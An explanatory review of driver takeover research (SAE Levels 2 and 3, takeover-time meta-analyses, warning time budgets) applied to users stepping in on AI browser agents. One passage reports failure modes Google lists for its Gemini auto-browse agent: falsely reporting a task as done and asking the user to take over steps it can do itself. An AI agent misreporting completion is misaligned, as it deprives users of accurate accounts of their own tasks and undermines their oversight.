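# Taking back control from driving automation, and what it predicts for users who step in on an AI agent

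## What a takeover is, in a car and in an AI agent's task

A takeover is the transfer of a task from a machine to the person using it. The term comes from research on automated driving. A car that steers and brakes by itself still meets situations its software cannot handle, such as a blocked lane or the end of a motorway, and the driver then has to take control. Since about 2010, engineers and psychologists have run hundreds of experiments on takeovers, many in driving simulators. They have measured how long drivers take to respond, what drivers know about the traffic at that moment, and how well they drive afterwards.

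Users of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on someone's behalf, now face a similar situation. An agent might spend twenty minutes comparing hotels and filling in forms before its user has to step in. The user then takes over a half-finished booking and may not have watched the clicks that produced it.

### What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of the driver

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5 (a car that can drive itself everywhere). Takeover research is mostly about Levels 2 and 3.

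At Level 2, or partial automation, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. EVMagz reports that under Chinese national standards, the driver remains responsible for all driving tasks and any accident at this level. At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, such as on highways or in traffic jams (Li, 2025, *China approves first Level 3 vehicles*). The driver may then look away and do what researchers call non-driving tasks, such as reading or using a phone. But the driver must respond to a takeover request, which is a signal from the automation to resume control.

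The level numbers do not rank cars by skill. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes systems BMW has offered at both levels. The Level 3 system, Personal Pilot L3, works on motorways at up to 60 km/h, and the driver can read emails while it runs. The Level 2 system, Motorway Assistant, works at up to 130 km/h, lets the driver take both hands off the wheel, and changes lanes once the driver confirms with a glance. It can drive more than twice as fast as the Level 3 system, but it is still Level 2 because the driver has to watch the road.

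How a takeover begins also depends on who is doing the monitoring. A Level 3 driver can wait for a signal, but a Level 2 driver has to notice silent failures, which are errors that the automation does not detect or announce. Silent failures can happen at Level 3 too, where the driver is even less likely to catch them. At either level the driver may be out of the loop, meaning that they have stopped steering or following the traffic and don't know enough to resume driving at once. This is allowed at Level 3 but breaches the driver's duty at Level 2, though a person with little to do for an hour may well lapse into it.

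A private buyer looking for a new Level 3 car in late 2026 will have very few options. In January Mercedes-Benz paused Drive Pilot, which had been the only Level 3 system for personal cars in the United States, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. In February a BMW spokesperson said that the 7 Series would lose its Level 3 option with the facelift due in late April. The company's reasons included limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Both carmakers have turned to more capable Level 2 systems.

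China is slowly moving the other way. Its industry ministry granted the first conditional Level 3 approvals in December 2025 and was working on a second batch in October 2026, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). The two approved sedans, from Changan and BAIC, may drive themselves only in congested traffic, without changing lanes, on highways and urban expressways in Beijing and Chongqing, according to Yicai Global's *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs*. Approval has not led to public sales. At the end of 2025, Changan reserved its 46 Level 3 cars for certified drivers, Caixin Global (2025) reported, and in April 2026 TechInsights (2026) described the Chinese programmes as validation exercises, not commercial launches. Volkswagen aims to have its own Level 3 technology ready by 2027.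 General Motors plans to start its eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, according to Walford's *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* (2026).

### One takeover on a timeline

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 120 km/h, about 33 metres per second, while its driver watches a video. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on takeovers and set out the usual sequence. With the intermediate steps filled in, it runs like this:

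1. Automated driving. The car handles steering, speed and distance. The driver is busy with the video.
2. System limit. The car's sensors pick up something 233 metres ahead that lies outside the conditions for which engineers designed the system, say a blocked lane.
3. Takeover request. The car gives a tone, a light, a vibration or some mixture of them, and may begin to slow down. Two clocks start.
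4. Eyes back to the road. The driver drops the video and looks up.
5. Hands on the wheel. The driver is now physically ready to steer, perhaps without yet knowing where to.
6. First deliberate input. The driver steers or brakes on purpose. The first clock stops, and its reading is the takeover time.
7. Stable driving. The driver has passed the obstacle and settled into a lane at a steady speed.

The second clock measures the time budget, the time between the request and the moment the automation can no longer cope. Researchers calculate it from distance and speed, assuming the car keeps its speed and lane. Here 233 metres at 33 metres per second gives 7 seconds. At 60 km/h the same distance would give 14 seconds.

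An early experiment by Gold and colleagues, which Liang and colleagues tabulate, used this speed and this budget. Its drivers made their first deliberate input after 2.89 seconds on average. By then a car holding its speed would have covered 96 metres, leaving about 4 seconds and 137 metres for the manoeuvre. Takeover times vary widely with the driver and the situation, so the 2.89-second figure is only an illustration.

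The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as running from the request to "the start of manual driving", which researchers interpret in two ways. Some measure until the driver is ready to act, with hands back on the wheel or a finger on the button that switches the automation off. Others measure until the driver makes a conscious input, which they usually detect when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves past 10% of its travel. Liang and colleagues use the later moment because the time drivers take to get their hands in place hardly changes from one scenario to another; the movement is probably close to a reflex. Measuring only until the hands are in place would miss most of what makes one takeover harder than another. Because researchers use different endpoints, two papers can report different takeover times for identical behaviour, and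 a figure is of little use unless the reader knows which endpoint it uses.

A wheel turned by 2 degrees shows that the driver has acted, but the driver may not have seen a van in the next lane. Researchers also measure situation awareness and takeover quality, because a driver can respond quickly and score badly on both. Situation awareness means perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. Takeover quality is how safely and smoothly the person drives after resuming control.

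In a silent failure, the car makes no takeover request, so takeover time starts at the critical event, such as when the car begins to drift out of its lane.

### How a user steps in on an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps on a person's behalf. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent clicks, types, runs code, moves files and sometimes spends money. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, add that agents work under limited direct supervision, which makes them convenient but also puts the user out of the loop. A task can last from a few minutes to several hours.

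Stepping in means pausing, correcting or replacing an agent before it finishes its task. Feng and colleagues examined 22 agent systems and distinguished interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user takes direct control of the browser or of particular steps. They point out that in both cases the agent may be halfway through an action when the user steps in, so designers have to decide whether it should abort at once or finish the step, and how the user can undo what has already happened.

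*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) shows the full range of possibilities in one system, a Microsoft research prototype in which a user and a team of agents share a task. In the paper's example, an employee wants to book a shuttle to work. The employee first corrects the agents' plan so that it uses the right booking link and pick-up spot. While the agents are working, the employee interrupts and picks a different seat by clicking in the agents' own browser. The employee then starts a second task, a summary of new research papers, and the system later calls them back to enter payment details and approve the booking.

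The prototype lets users pause the work, redirect it with new instructions, answer a question, or do some of the steps themselves. These actions take very different amounts of effort. Approving a booking takes one click if the user trusts what came before it, but to choose another seat, the user has to find out how far the agents have got with the booking.

Magentic-UI is meant to interrupt its user only for help or clarification, and only after other agents in the team have failed at the step. Mozannar and colleagues settled on this rule through informal testing because, they say, they had no reliable signal for when to interrupt. Carmakers, by contrast, know some of the conditions their systems cannot handle.

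A good current example for ordinary users is auto browse, a Chrome feature in which Google's Gemini AI model works through websites in its own tab. Google first offered it to subscribers to its most expensive AI plans in early 2026. McNeal (2026) reports in *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* that Google opened it in December to the cheaper AI Plus plan in the United States and India.

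Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes the controls for taking over a task. The user types in a task, reads through Gemini's plan and clicks "Start Task". According to 9to5Google (2026), a side panel then shows each step as it happens, and the user can visit other sites in the meantime. When a step needs the user, a "Check your task" alert appears at the top of the browser. Sometimes the user only has to confirm, for example before Gemini sends a message, submits a form or schedules an event. Gemini may leave other steps entirely to the user, such as completing a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account. For these, the user clicks "Take over task", does the step in Gemini's tab and clicks "Give back task" to return control, which is called a handback. The user can also take over at any time without an alert, or end the task with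 "Stop".

Google lists ways this can go wrong, and two of them are also familiar from research on driving automation. Gemini may report a task as done when it is not, which is a silent failure. It may also ask the user to take over a step that it can normally do itself, which amounts to a needless takeover request.

Auto browse resembles Level 2 in what it expects of users and Level 3 in how its interface works. Google describes monitoring as "the most important way to protect against risk" and, as with a Level 2 driver, holds users responsible for what happens, including unexpected purchases by Gemini. But the interface lets users leave and relies on an alert to bring them back, as a Level 3 car does, and Gemini can run several tasks at once, which nobody could watch closely. Feng and colleagues see the same weakness in "watch mode", a setting in which some agents require direct supervision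 on sensitive sites such as banks. They compare it with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, where drivers must keep their hands on the wheel but may still stop paying attention.

These interfaces change quickly and do not always work. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* describes a product that the company has since withdrawn. Users could choose "Take over browser" to log in to a site, but after they handed back control, the agent sometimes had to set up the run again or prompt them a second time. In the cloud browser of its successor, ChatGPT Work, users approve websites, sign in through a secure form and review requests for confirmation. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer got prompts to take over manually but could not, because the interface had frozen.

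When handing back control, a user may have to tell the agent what has changed, a burden that drivers hardly have. A car's sensors detect where the driver has left it on the road, but an agent may have no record of what the user did while in control. Magentic-UI displays a reminder to tell the agent about any changes.

### The two cases side by side

| | Level 3 car | Browser agent such as auto browse |
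|---|---|---|
| Who starts the takeover | The car, with a takeover request, or the driver at any time | The agent, with an alert, or the user at any time |
| What the person must understand | The traffic around the car and the hazard ahead | The goal, the steps the agent has taken and the state in which it has left the website or files |
| What the person must do | Steer or brake, usually within seconds | Confirm, answer, redirect, or do the step and hand the task back |
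| What happens if nobody responds | The car may slow down by itself, but the time budget keeps running | After an alert, the agent pauses at that step; without one, it carries on |

Google's instructions mention no deadline for answering an alert, so a user of auto browse may not have a limited time budget as a driver does. The user may also have far more to catch up on than a driver. These differences make driving a poor model for some parts of an agent takeover and a model that only needs adjusting for others.

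Researchers have measured most of what is in the car column, but they have only begun to do so for the AI agent column. When a person must step in halfway through an agent's task, what do the findings about drivers predict about how long they will need, how much they will know, and how well they will carry on the work? And do the first studies of people interrupting, correcting and replacing AI agents support those predictions?

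## How long drivers take to resume control

In a typical experiment, drivers begin to steer or brake a little under three seconds after the takeover request. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in driving simulators. The 520 mean takeover times from these studies, one for each group of drivers or test condition, averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

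Drivers near the two ends of that range faced very different tasks. In an experiment by De Winter and colleagues, participants had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds. Politis and colleagues gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and the drivers took nearly 20 seconds to resume control. Both figures count as takeover times, so the 2.72-second average means little unless one knows what makes takeovers faster or slower.

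Zhang and colleagues included a study only if it had a clear point at which to start timing the driver's response. They left out experiments in which drivers could see the obstacle some seconds before the request to take over, because it was unclear whether the drivers had responded to the obstacle or the request. They were less strict about the end point, which could be braking, steering or pressing a button. They gave a study with 20 participants the same weight as one with more than 100, so that a few large studies would not dominate the result.

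### Three analyses of the same studies

Zhang and colleagues first took each study that had compared two conditions, such as driving with and without a phone in the hand, and subtracted one mean takeover time from the other. They then averaged these differences across all the studies that had made the same comparison. Because everything else in each experiment stayed the same, the average difference can be attributed to the phone. The method's weakness is that each comparison rests on only 4 to 17 studies.

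A correlation across all 520 means uses far more data. The researchers coded 18 features of each experiment, from the drivers' average age to the kind of signal, and checked which ones were associated with long or short times. But features of experiments tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. Drivers who had to choose between braking and steering took 2.66 seconds on average, while drivers who only had to keep the car steady in its lane took 3.43. This is more likely because researchers tend to put hard choices into urgent scenarios, where everyone responds quickly, than because hard choices make people faster.

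To separate the effects of these bundled features, Zhang and colleagues fitted a linear mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the contribution of several features at once. The model also gives each study its own baseline, so a laboratory that consistently records slow times does not distort the comparison.

The table shows the differences within studies beside the regression's estimates. The regression's baseline is a common kind of experiment in which the car is at Level 3, the request to take over includes a sound, the driver is looking at a fixed screen or something similar, the situation is urgent and no other traffic matters. The mean time for this baseline is 2.15 seconds.

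| Comparison | Average difference within studies | Regression estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Large time budget against small | 1.35 s longer | 2.15 s if urgent, 3.43 s if not |
| Handheld device against none | 1.33 s longer | 2.15 s without, 2.71 s with |
| Visual task, hands free, against no task | 0.29 s longer | 1.95 s without a visual task, 2.15 s with |
| Second takeover against first | 1.00 s shorter | Not in the model |
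| Any request against none | 0.58 s shorter | Not in the model |
| Sound against a visual-only signal | 1.41 s shorter | 2.66 s without sound, 2.15 s with |
| Vibration against a visual-only signal | 1.41 s shorter | 2.15 s with sound alone, 1.80 s with both |
| Eyes closed against alert with no task | 1.19 s longer | Not in the model |
| Request that drivers can anticipate | 0.54 s shorter | Not in the model |
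| Other traffic against none | 0.49 s longer | 2.15 s without, 2.58 s with |

The within-study differences for sound, vibration, closed eyes, anticipation and traffic each come from five or fewer studies, too few to reach statistical significance in the test Zhang and colleagues used. The other differences are significant.

Drivers take far longer to resume control when they are holding a phone than when they are watching a video on a mounted screen. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms from the task to the controls took longer than noticing the request and working out what it meant. Tasks that only required listening, or that put a heavy load on memory, had no significant effect on takeover time in the regression. Takeover time therefore depends more on what the driver's hands and eyes are doing than on how hard the driver is thinking, though a driver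 who is thinking about something else may still drive badly afterwards.

A driver who is reading may not see a purely visual signal. Favaro, Eurich and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 40 people in a simulator both a sound and an icon on the central console. Half reported that they had not seen the icon.

The second-takeover effect casts some doubt on the 2.72-second average. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same participants completed several conditions, so many of the pooled times come from people who had taken over before, perhaps a few minutes earlier. Participants also knew they were in an experiment about automated driving. A car owner whose Level 3 system has not requested a takeover in weeks is more like a participant on the first trial, and will probably take longer to resume control than the published averages.

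### The regression as a formula

The regression predicts the natural logarithm of the mean takeover time, because the 520 means have a long tail of slow values and a log-normal curve fits them better than a bell curve does. With the coefficients rounded, it reads:

ln(takeover time) = 1.062 + 0.285 × Level 3 − 0.213 × sound − 0.180 × vibration + 0.098 × visual task + 0.231 × handheld device − 0.466 × high urgency − 0.219 × medium urgency + 0.182 × other traffic + study term + residual

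Each named feature is 1 if present and 0 if not. The full version also has terms for studies that did not report a feature, but none of these terms is significant. The study term is each study's own baseline, and the residual is what the other terms don't explain.

For the common kind of experiment described above, the sum is 1.062 + 0.285 − 0.213 + 0.098 − 0.466 = 0.766. This is the logarithm of the time in seconds, so the time is e^0.766, or 2.15 seconds.

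Using a handheld device adds 0.231 to the logarithm of the takeover time, which multiplies the time itself by 1.26, whatever it was before. The device adds about 0.6 seconds in an urgent situation (from 2.15 to 2.71) and about 0.9 seconds in a non-urgent one (from 3.43 to 4.32). The larger increase in non-urgent situations follows from the form of the equation, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it separately.

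In their regression, Zhang and colleagues estimate the variance between studies at 0.136, much larger than the remaining variance of 0.038, so experiments that match on every coded feature can still produce very different times. They suspect that this comes from differences they could not code, such as driving speed, the intensity of the request and how tired the drivers were. The regression is a good guide to which features slow drivers down and roughly by how much, but a carmaker could not use it to predict the takeover time in a new car model.

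### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

In all three analyses, urgency has one of the largest effects on takeover time. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds when a collision was 8 seconds away or less, or when drivers were told to react as fast as possible. They averaged 3.03 seconds when drivers had 8 to 15 seconds, and 3.95 seconds when drivers had more time or no collision was foreseeable.

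Part of this pattern could come from how researchers record takeover times. A driver who has 5 seconds before a collision cannot have a takeover time of 8 seconds, and the mean usually excludes drivers who never respond. Short time budgets would therefore give short averages even if drivers did not hurry.

But most drivers respond well before that limit. Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), reviewed 25 papers and found mean takeover times of 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds when drivers had 4, 6 and 7 seconds to take over. On average, they used about half of the available time or a little less.

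Payre and colleagues varied the time budget within one of the 25 experiments. Their drivers took 8.7 seconds to resume control when they had 30 seconds, and 4.3 seconds in an emergency when they had only 2, which was too late. After the emergency, they took 6.8 seconds to respond to a second 30-second request. Eriksson suggests that the emergency may have left them with a sense of urgency. Practice could also explain the faster response, since drivers are generally faster the second time.

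Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of urgency with a distinction from the psychologist Heikki Summala's research on ordinary braking, between how fast a driver can respond (ability) and how fast the driver feels the need to (motivation). When drivers have time to spare, they check their mirrors and adjust their seating position before they touch the controls, because nothing forces them to act as soon as they could.

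The results on age fit this explanation. Simple reactions slow with age, so if takeover time mainly measured ability, older drivers should be clearly slower. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even though the studies that compared age groups included some with drivers as far apart as 20 and 70 years old. They suggest that older drivers may be more cautious and take over promptly when they don't strictly have to, or may get less absorbed in other tasks. Both suggestions are no more than plausible, and some experiments do find older drivers slower.

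If motivation matters this much, takeover times measure different things in different experiments. Urgent experiments come close to measuring how fast drivers can act. When drivers have plenty of time, they can choose how quickly to respond, so their takeover times don't show that they needed that long.

### When nothing is urgent

Most takeovers in a working Level 3 car should be routine, such as when the car approaches its motorway exit. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) noticed that researchers had hardly studied such takeovers and designed an experiment to study them. The thesis describes the experiment in detail.

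Twenty-six drivers travelled in a Jaguar XJ simulator at 70 mph on a three-lane motorway in moderate traffic. In one drive they monitored the automation, and in another they read *National Geographic*. Every 30 to 45 seconds, a voice and an icon prompted them either to resume control or to return it to the automation. There was no obstacle, and the car would have kept driving if they had ignored the request. They were told to comply only when they felt it was safe.

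Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and both extremes occurred when they were only monitoring, without a magazine to read. The median was 4.57 seconds without reading and 6.06 seconds with it, compared with 2.47 seconds in the earlier papers that Eriksson reviewed. Reading also widened the spread of the middle half of the times from 1.6 to 2.4 seconds.

Eriksson gives two possible reasons for the extra second and a half. Drivers had to put the magazine down, and they may also have waited until they felt ready to switch tasks. Drivers who were reading also reported more time pressure, although the car set no deadline. They may have been unsure how long the car could manage without them, or they may have felt rushed by picking up and putting down the magazine so often.

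The long times are striking because these drivers were well practised by the end. A request of one kind or the other came at least every 45 seconds, and repetition normally speeds drivers up. The times also show why studies of emergencies are a poor basis for planning ordinary handovers. In the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), Eriksson warns that a short lead time taken from such studies could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake hard. A driver may have to do these things to avoid a crash, but on the way to a motorway exit they would endanger everyone nearby.

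This experiment is a closer match for people who use AI agents than the urgent ones, since a browser agent's alerts often have no deadline. The drivers' response times do not carry over, because finishing a half-made booking is a different task from taking hold of a steering wheel. But the pattern may carry over, with users differing widely in how soon they respond and many taking longer than they need. If so, a slow response would be weak evidence that the user found the alert confusing.

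### Why the mean misleads

Most takeover times cluster at the fast end of the range, but a few drivers take two or three times as long as the rest. These slow drivers pull the mean above the median. In the 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher. More than half of the drivers are therefore faster than the mean, and the slow ones can take much longer than the mean.

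An experiment by Li and colleagues from 2018 shows how much this can matter. Liang and colleagues list its results for older drivers who were reading when the request came. Their mean takeover time was 4.33 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. Suppose that the individual times follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The share of drivers who take longer than 7 seconds then follows in three steps:

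1. The variance of the logarithms is ln(1 + (1.84 ÷ 4.33)²) = 0.166, so their standard deviation is 0.407.
2. The mean of the logarithms is ln(4.33) − 0.166 ÷ 2 = 1.383. This corresponds to a median of 4.0 seconds.
3. The logarithm of 7 is 1.946, which lies (1.946 − 1.383) ÷ 0.407 = 1.38 standard deviations above the mean. In a bell curve, about 8% of values lie beyond that point.

If takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, about one driver in twelve would need more than 7 seconds to resume control, even though the mean is well under 5. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives a similar share, about 7%. The two differ much more beyond 10 seconds, where the log-normal distribution predicts about 12 drivers in 1,000 and the normal distribution predicts only 1.

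These drivers were not under time pressure, so the calculation does not mean that 8% of them would fail to meet a 7-second deadline. Liang and colleagues class the scenario as low urgency, meaning that either no collision was foreseeable or one was at least 15 seconds away. With only 7 seconds, many of the slower drivers would presumably have hurried. The calculation shows how far a distribution can stretch beyond its mean, but a separate experiment would be needed to measure how much of that tail disappears under pressure.

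Conditions that slow the average driver usually also widen the differences between drivers. Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation of takeover time. A modest increase in the mean can therefore come with a larger increase in the share of very slow drivers. The younger readers in Li's experiment had a mean of 3.61 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.79, which by the same calculation puts about 5% of them beyond 7 seconds. The older drivers' mean was 20% higher, but their estimated share beyond 7 seconds was about two-thirds higher.

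Even a good estimate of the slowest takeover times in an experiment would leave out the most dangerous cases. Zhang and colleagues point out that accidents may come from very rare takeover times, such as that of a driver who has fallen asleep at the wheel, and an experiment with 20 alert volunteers will almost never include one. They therefore decline to derive a safe time budget from their data, and ask researchers to publish every takeover time so that others can study the whole distribution.

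### From the simulator to the road

Only 5 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis used a real car. Whether that matters depends on whether a simulator needs absolute validity or only relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity if drivers take the same number of seconds to resume control in it as they would on the road. It has relative validity if a factor such as holding a phone slows drivers down in both places, though perhaps by different amounts.

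The absolute numbers are open to doubt because nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so participants may feel less need to hurry. Better simulators do not seem to produce different times, but they don't remove this doubt, since they pose no danger to the driver either. The means averaged 2.67 seconds on desktop simulators, 2.84 seconds in those with a car cabin or a wide view, and 2.57 seconds in a group that combined moving simulators with the few real cars.

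Eriksson directly compared takeover times on the road with those from the Jaguar simulator. Twelve drivers used the Autopilot system of a Tesla Model S on two English motorways, and a tablet beside the instruments gave the same kind of spoken and visual requests as in the simulator. The on-road times were distributed much like the simulator times, and Eriksson concluded that the simulator has relative validity. However, the road test was undemanding, because the drivers had taken extra training for insurance purposes, had a safety driver beside them, and did not read magazines. The two groups were also made up of different people, so the study compares the distributions of times, not how any one driver behaves in both settings.

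A much larger set of takeovers comes from California, where companies test self-driving prototypes on public roads with a human driver as backup. According to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019), the state at first required companies to report how long the driver took to resume control each time the automation disengaged. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019), in *"Human" Problems in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports from 2014 to 2017. In Liang and colleagues' summary, these cover 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, whose mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The overall average was 1.14 seconds, which is so close to the bottom of that range that most of the takeovers must come from one or more companies with fast mean times.

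Liang and colleagues compare this 1.14 seconds with the meta-analysis's 2.72 seconds and take the difference as a sign that real cars and simulators can give substantially different results. But the drivers also differed. California's test drivers had to monitor the car at all times, as Favaro and colleagues note in their simulator report, and some were professionals. They resemble attentive Level 2 drivers more than Level 3 drivers watching a video. The regression gives 1.47 seconds for Level 2 automation with an urgent event, a request with sound, no visual task and no other traffic. This removes most of the gap without adjusting for the difference between road and simulator, and training might account for some of the rest.

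The California data show that alert drivers who expect trouble can respond in about a second on a real road, but they don't show how a private owner would respond after half an hour of emails. Favarò's *Autonomous vehicles' disengagements* also describes the companies' data as fragmented and finds several shortcomings in the rules behind them, so small differences between manufacturers deserve little weight.

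A more recent dataset, described in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026), contains 16,446 takeovers by 364 ordinary drivers of cars with Level 2 systems. Some recordings come from the Tampa area in Florida, and volunteers contributed the rest. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the system switched off to ten seconds after. Many drivers took over just to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. Excluding these cases leaves 6,206 takeovers in which the driver had been keeping to a lane or following another car.

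Takeover time is usually measured from a request to take over, and most of these takeovers had no request. The moment the system switched off is a poor substitute, because in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before then, which would make the takeover time negative. The median lead was just 0.08 seconds, and it depends partly on how each system works, since pressing the brake often switches the system off.

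A takeover begins in the seconds before the driver acts, as the driver watches a situation develop. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of braking to what drivers did after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster, relative to the remaining gap, than the model predicted for a human driver. This is consistent with drivers stepping in when the car fails to brake as they would, although the recordings cannot show what any driver noticed or expected.

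The clips also show that the danger may still be growing after the driver's first input, which is where the usual measure of takeover time stops. Wang and Zhou tracked the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, in 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Where drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. It took a median of about 2.1 seconds for the car to stop closing in or for the time to collision to recover to its earlier level.

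The recordings come from real drivers in real traffic, with no experimenter influencing their behaviour. But the cars were at Level 2, so the drivers were supposed to be watching the road, and a few people contributed far more clips than others. The cameras also pointed forwards, so they did not record who was looking at a phone. The recordings therefore cannot show whether a driver who has spent ten minutes watching a video responds as quickly on a motorway as in a simulator.

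## How much warning drivers need and what the request should say

The designers of a Level 3 car have to decide how long before a problem the car should ask the driver to take over, and what the request should say. Many researchers settled on seven seconds of warning, largely because of one small experiment.

### Five seconds or seven

*“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator with a full car body. The car drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane motorway while the driver did a visually demanding task on either a handheld tablet or a console screen. To create a worst case, the researchers told the drivers that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it requested a takeover.

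After about 14 minutes, a tone and an icon signaled drivers to take back control. At the same moment, the vehicle ahead, which had been blocking the view, swerved into the middle lane and revealed an accident. It was 5 seconds away for half the drivers and 7 for the rest. They could brake to a stop or move into the middle lane, which the researchers had kept clear. Each driver met the accident only once, so practice could not speed anyone up. Another 17 employees drove the same route manually, without a warning tone.

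The table shows the results for the 28 drivers who used automation and were kept in the analysis. The last row combines braking and steering forces, and a high value means an abrupt manoeuvre.

| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 15 | 13 |
| First deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| First input of either kind | 2.10 s | 2.89 s |
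| Time left after that input | 2.90 s | 4.11 s |
| Peak acceleration | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |

Drivers given 7 seconds' warning instead of 5 used about 0.8 of the extra two seconds to look and decide, and the other 1.2 for the manoeuvre. They braked less often, and more of them simply steered around the accident. Gold and colleagues interpret heavy braking as a sign that drivers had too little time, because a driver who doesn't know what is in the next lane can brake to gain time to check. Three of the drivers given 5 seconds stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

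The case for 7 seconds over 5 is weaker than its later fame suggests. The two groups did not differ significantly in peak acceleration, though with 13 and 15 drivers, only a large difference would have been significant. The difference between automated and manual driving is much clearer. Drivers who had been steering all along reached a peak acceleration of only 2.89 m/s² when the accident appeared 5 seconds ahead, and 1.78 m/s² when it appeared 7 seconds ahead.

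Lack of time cannot explain all of that gap. The manual drivers with 5 seconds, excluding one who acted before the accident came into view, had about 3.8 seconds left after their first input. The automated drivers with 7 seconds had 4.1 seconds left and still drove more abruptly. The comparison includes only five manual drivers, but it fits Gold and colleagues' explanation that the automated drivers were still working out where they were.

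Few of the drivers using automation in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, so nobody hit anything, but a car in the blind spot would have made a collision likely. Seven seconds was the better of the two warning times tested, but drivers given 7 seconds still did worse than people who had been driving manually throughout. Even so, 7 seconds became a standard setting for later experiments.

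### The time budget as a sum

Liang and colleagues found in their review that researchers have recommended time budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations vary partly with driving speed. Tanshi and Söffker, for example, judged 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Researchers also disagree about what a budget is for, since some look for the shortest one that prevents crashes and others for the one drivers like best.

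Liang and colleagues therefore propose a formula in place of a single number:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time a driver has left after the first deliberate input to brake, change lanes and settle down. An experimenter can calculate it afterwards by subtraction, as in the table above. A car would have to predict how long this driver will take to make that first input, add a buffer chosen in advance, and send the request that many seconds before its limit.

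Liang and colleagues estimated a suitable buffer by subtracting the takeover time from the recommended budget in each of ten studies. The buffers average 6.00 seconds and the takeover times 2.65 seconds, which would make a budget of 8.65 seconds. They conclude that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

The 6.00 seconds is a rough figure. Repeating the subtraction study by study gives buffers from 3.9 to 11.9 seconds. The largest comes from an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who recommended 15 seconds, and without it the average falls to 5.3 seconds. The recommendations also depend on which budgets the researchers tested. An experiment that compares 4 seconds with 7 can show that 7 is better, but not that it is enough. In eight of the eleven studies for which the review lists a recommended budget, the recommendation was at least as long as the longest budget tested.

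The formula is also harder to apply because its two terms depend on each other. In their meta-analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that drivers respond more slowly when they have more time. In Gold's study, drivers who got two more seconds of budget had only 1.2 more seconds of buffer. A carmaker who wants to add two seconds of buffer may therefore have to send the request more than three seconds earlier.

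An average takeover time is also the wrong number to put into the formula, because it leaves slower drivers with less time for the manoeuvre. With a budget of 8.65 seconds, a driver who takes 7 seconds to act has 1.65 seconds left. Liang and colleagues see the buffer partly as protection against bad predictions.

### Whether a request can come too early

Liang and colleagues argue that asking drivers to take over earlier helps only up to a point. They draw the relationship as an upside-down U, in which takeovers improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, reach their best, and then slowly get worse.

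The right half of this curve is a hypothesis. Liang and colleagues call it qualitative, did not fit it to data, and propose simulator experiments to test it. They expect safety to stay high beyond the peak, while efficiency and the driver's experience of the takeover decline.

The studies they cite support a levelling-off better than a decline. Wan and Wu tested six time budgets between 3 and 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable, because much longer budgets did not make takeovers significantly safer. Yin and Pan found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, which is evidence against a decline in comfort, at least for that group. Huang and Pitts warn that drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm and decide not to respond. But they tested budgets of 4 and 7 seconds and recommended 7, so their experiment did not include an early request.

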